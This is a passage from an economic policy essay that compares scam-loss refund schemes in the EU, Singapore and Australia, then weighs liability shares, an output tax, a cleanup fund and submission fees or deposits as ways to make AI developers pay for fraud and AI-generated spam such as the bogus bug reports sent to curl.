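Other governments have brought more companies into the arrangement.

| Place | Who pays | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
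| EU, planned | The bank, which can recover the money from an online platform | A fraudster posed as the bank; the platform pays if it knew of the fraudulent content and left it up | Many scams in which nobody poses as the bank |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank, or else the telecoms company | A phishing victim lost money and the company had neglected a listed duty | Scams in which victims knowingly send the money |
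| Australia, law of February 2025 | Banks, telecoms companies and platforms, once the government has brought their sector under the law | The company broke its duty to take reasonable steps against scams | Automatic refunds |

EU negotiators agreed on their plan in November 2025. Its rule on platforms is the closest model for making developers share the cost, because it addresses losses too small for each victim to sue over. A bank that has refunded 5,000 shoppers $200 each has a $1 million claim and a legal department to pursue it.

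Under Singapore's framework for certain scams, the bank pays the whole loss if it neglected its duties, for example by failing to send alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. This gives each company a clear list of duties and, as under negligence, little reason to do more. Singapore's total scam losses fell by almost 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, but much of that money went to scams the framework doesn't cover.

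### What a developer's share would need

The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or about 4% of all the internet crime losses reported to it. The true figure could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. But some of the frauds would have succeeded without it. Ideally, a developer's share should cover only the extra losses AI caused, which nobody can measure case by case.

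One approach would make developers pay a fixed percentage of the losses from their own models. A bank would refund victims as it does now, then charge the developer its percentage. At a 10% rate, the developer's share of the harm, s, would be 10%, or 5% if banks could trace only half of the frauds to a model.

The EU's rule on platforms suggests a more precise alternative. Suppose a fraudster uses one account to make fake advertisements that cheat 5,000 people out of $200 each, and a bank reports the account after the first 500 victims. The developer owes nothing if it closes the account, but if it ignores the report, it owes the $900,000 that the remaining 4,500 victims lose. Closing an account costs almost nothing, so the developer would nearly always do it.

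This would require signed marks or logs that connect an advertisement to an account, a standard way for banks to report it, and a deadline. It would also require a way to divide the cost when several tools contributed, as with Harry Chang's supplement video. The fraudster can open a new account, so developers would have to identify customers well enough to recognise him. He can also switch to an open-weight model. The rule also gives the developer no reason to prevent the first 500 losses. A percentage share works better for those.

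### A tax on AI output

Governments could tax developers without tracing individual outputs. Companies already count the words and seconds of video they sell, so tax offices could base the tax on those counts. The difficulty is setting a rate that reflects harm.

Suppose a million ten-second clips cause $1 million of fraud losses. A tax of $1 per clip would raise enough to compensate all the victims, and would double the price of a clip at Google's rate. Most of the money would come from honest customers. If one developer halved the harm from its clips, it would still pay $1 on each, so the tax wouldn't reward the safeguard. If each developer had its own rate, that developer's would fall to 50 cents, but someone would have to measure the harm per developer, which a tax on output was supposed to avoid.

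In the United States, vaccine manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A federal fund uses the money to compensate people injured by vaccines, without requiring proof of fault. The tax rate doesn't depend on how safe a vaccine is, so the fund's main purpose is compensation. Safety depends on regulators, who decide whether a vaccine may be sold. Most countries have no comparable approval process for AI models.

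A tax would also be easy to avoid. Users, especially those who make slop in bulk, could run an open-weight model at home or buy from a foreign provider that doesn't register.

### A fund like those for packaging

Many countries make the producers of packaging pay for its disposal. Since 2025, larger producers in Britain have paid a fee based on the weight and material of their household packaging. The first year's rate was £423 per tonne for plastic and £192 for glass, and the money goes to the local councils that collect the waste. Fees have begun to depend on how easily the packaging can be recycled, which rewards producers for making it easier to recycle.

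An AI version of a plastic-waste fund would collect money from developers and pay it to those who clean up the harm, such as software maintainers, hotlines and Wikipedia's editors. Plastic producers can be charged by weight, because weight is easy to check and a tonne of plastic costs about the same to collect whoever made it. Harm from AI output isn't proportional to volume, so the fund would need samples of harmful items and a way to tell which model made each one.

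Marks that identify which developer's model produced a harmful item could be used to divide the fund's costs, but they would give developers a reason to stop marking. Suppose the fund needs $10 million a year, and in a sample of harmful items, 40% carry developer A's mark, 10% carry developer B's, and half carry none. If only marked items count, A pays $8 million, B pays $2 million, and developers that don't mark their output pay nothing. A would save $8 million by removing its marks. The fund would therefore have to charge the unmarked half to developers that can't show they mark reliably. Developers outside the country's reach and anonymous publishers of modified models would still avoid paying, and the other developers would have to cover their share.

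The fund would also have to verify claims. A council has records of its refuse lorries' work, but only the volunteer knows how long a report took. Paying a standard amount per confirmed item would be simpler, but it would give claimants a reason to find as many items as possible. Large platforms would file the largest claims, even though they can best afford the work.

### Fees and deposits for submissions

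Submitters could also pay for the checking, as Dwork and Moni Naor once proposed for email. In his July 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl. He thought it would slow down bad reporters considerably, but he decided against it because it seemed hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the fee, and he didn't want the trouble of handling money. Neil Clarke, who edits Clarkesworld, rejected submission fees because they would shut out honest writers who can't afford them.

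A deposit works by making the sender think about the chance of being wrong. Suppose a reporter gains g from an accepted report, for instance in reputation, and loses a deposit D if the project rejects it. He sends the report only if

p × g > (1 − p) × D

where p is the chance that the project accepts it. If g is $100 and D is $50, p has to be above one in three. During curl's worst period in 2025, no more than one report in 20 was real, so a deposit would have stopped most of the senders who knew their odds. Some of them believed whatever their chatbot told them and would have paid at least once.

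A deposit would do little to shorten curl's present queue, because people who send accurate reports get their money back. Only a fee that the project keeps would limit those reports. But a fee high enough to cover the work, say $288, would give people a strong reason to publish the flaw or sell it to an attacker instead, which would leave curl less time to fix it. With a deposit, a project would also have to decide whether to refund someone who reported an ordinary bug as a vulnerability, and settling that might take longer than checking the report.

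Magazines and pull-request queues don't have this problem, because rejecting a story or a feature unread puts nobody in danger. Some software projects choose who may contribute instead of charging a fee. Ghostty, for example, is moving to contributions by invitation, with a discussion before anyone sends code, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. This takes newcomers' time rather than their money, and it keeps out careful strangers along with careless ones.

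A fee can also start only after the first few submissions. IJCAI, a large AI conference, charged $100 per paper in 2026 but exempted papers whose authors had submitted nothing else, and promised to spend the money on reviewing. A software project could accept two reports a month from anyone for free, so a student who found one flaw would pay nothing, and charge companies that send more for the time their reports take. The project would have to know who is behind each account, or a sender could split fifty reports among twenty-five names.
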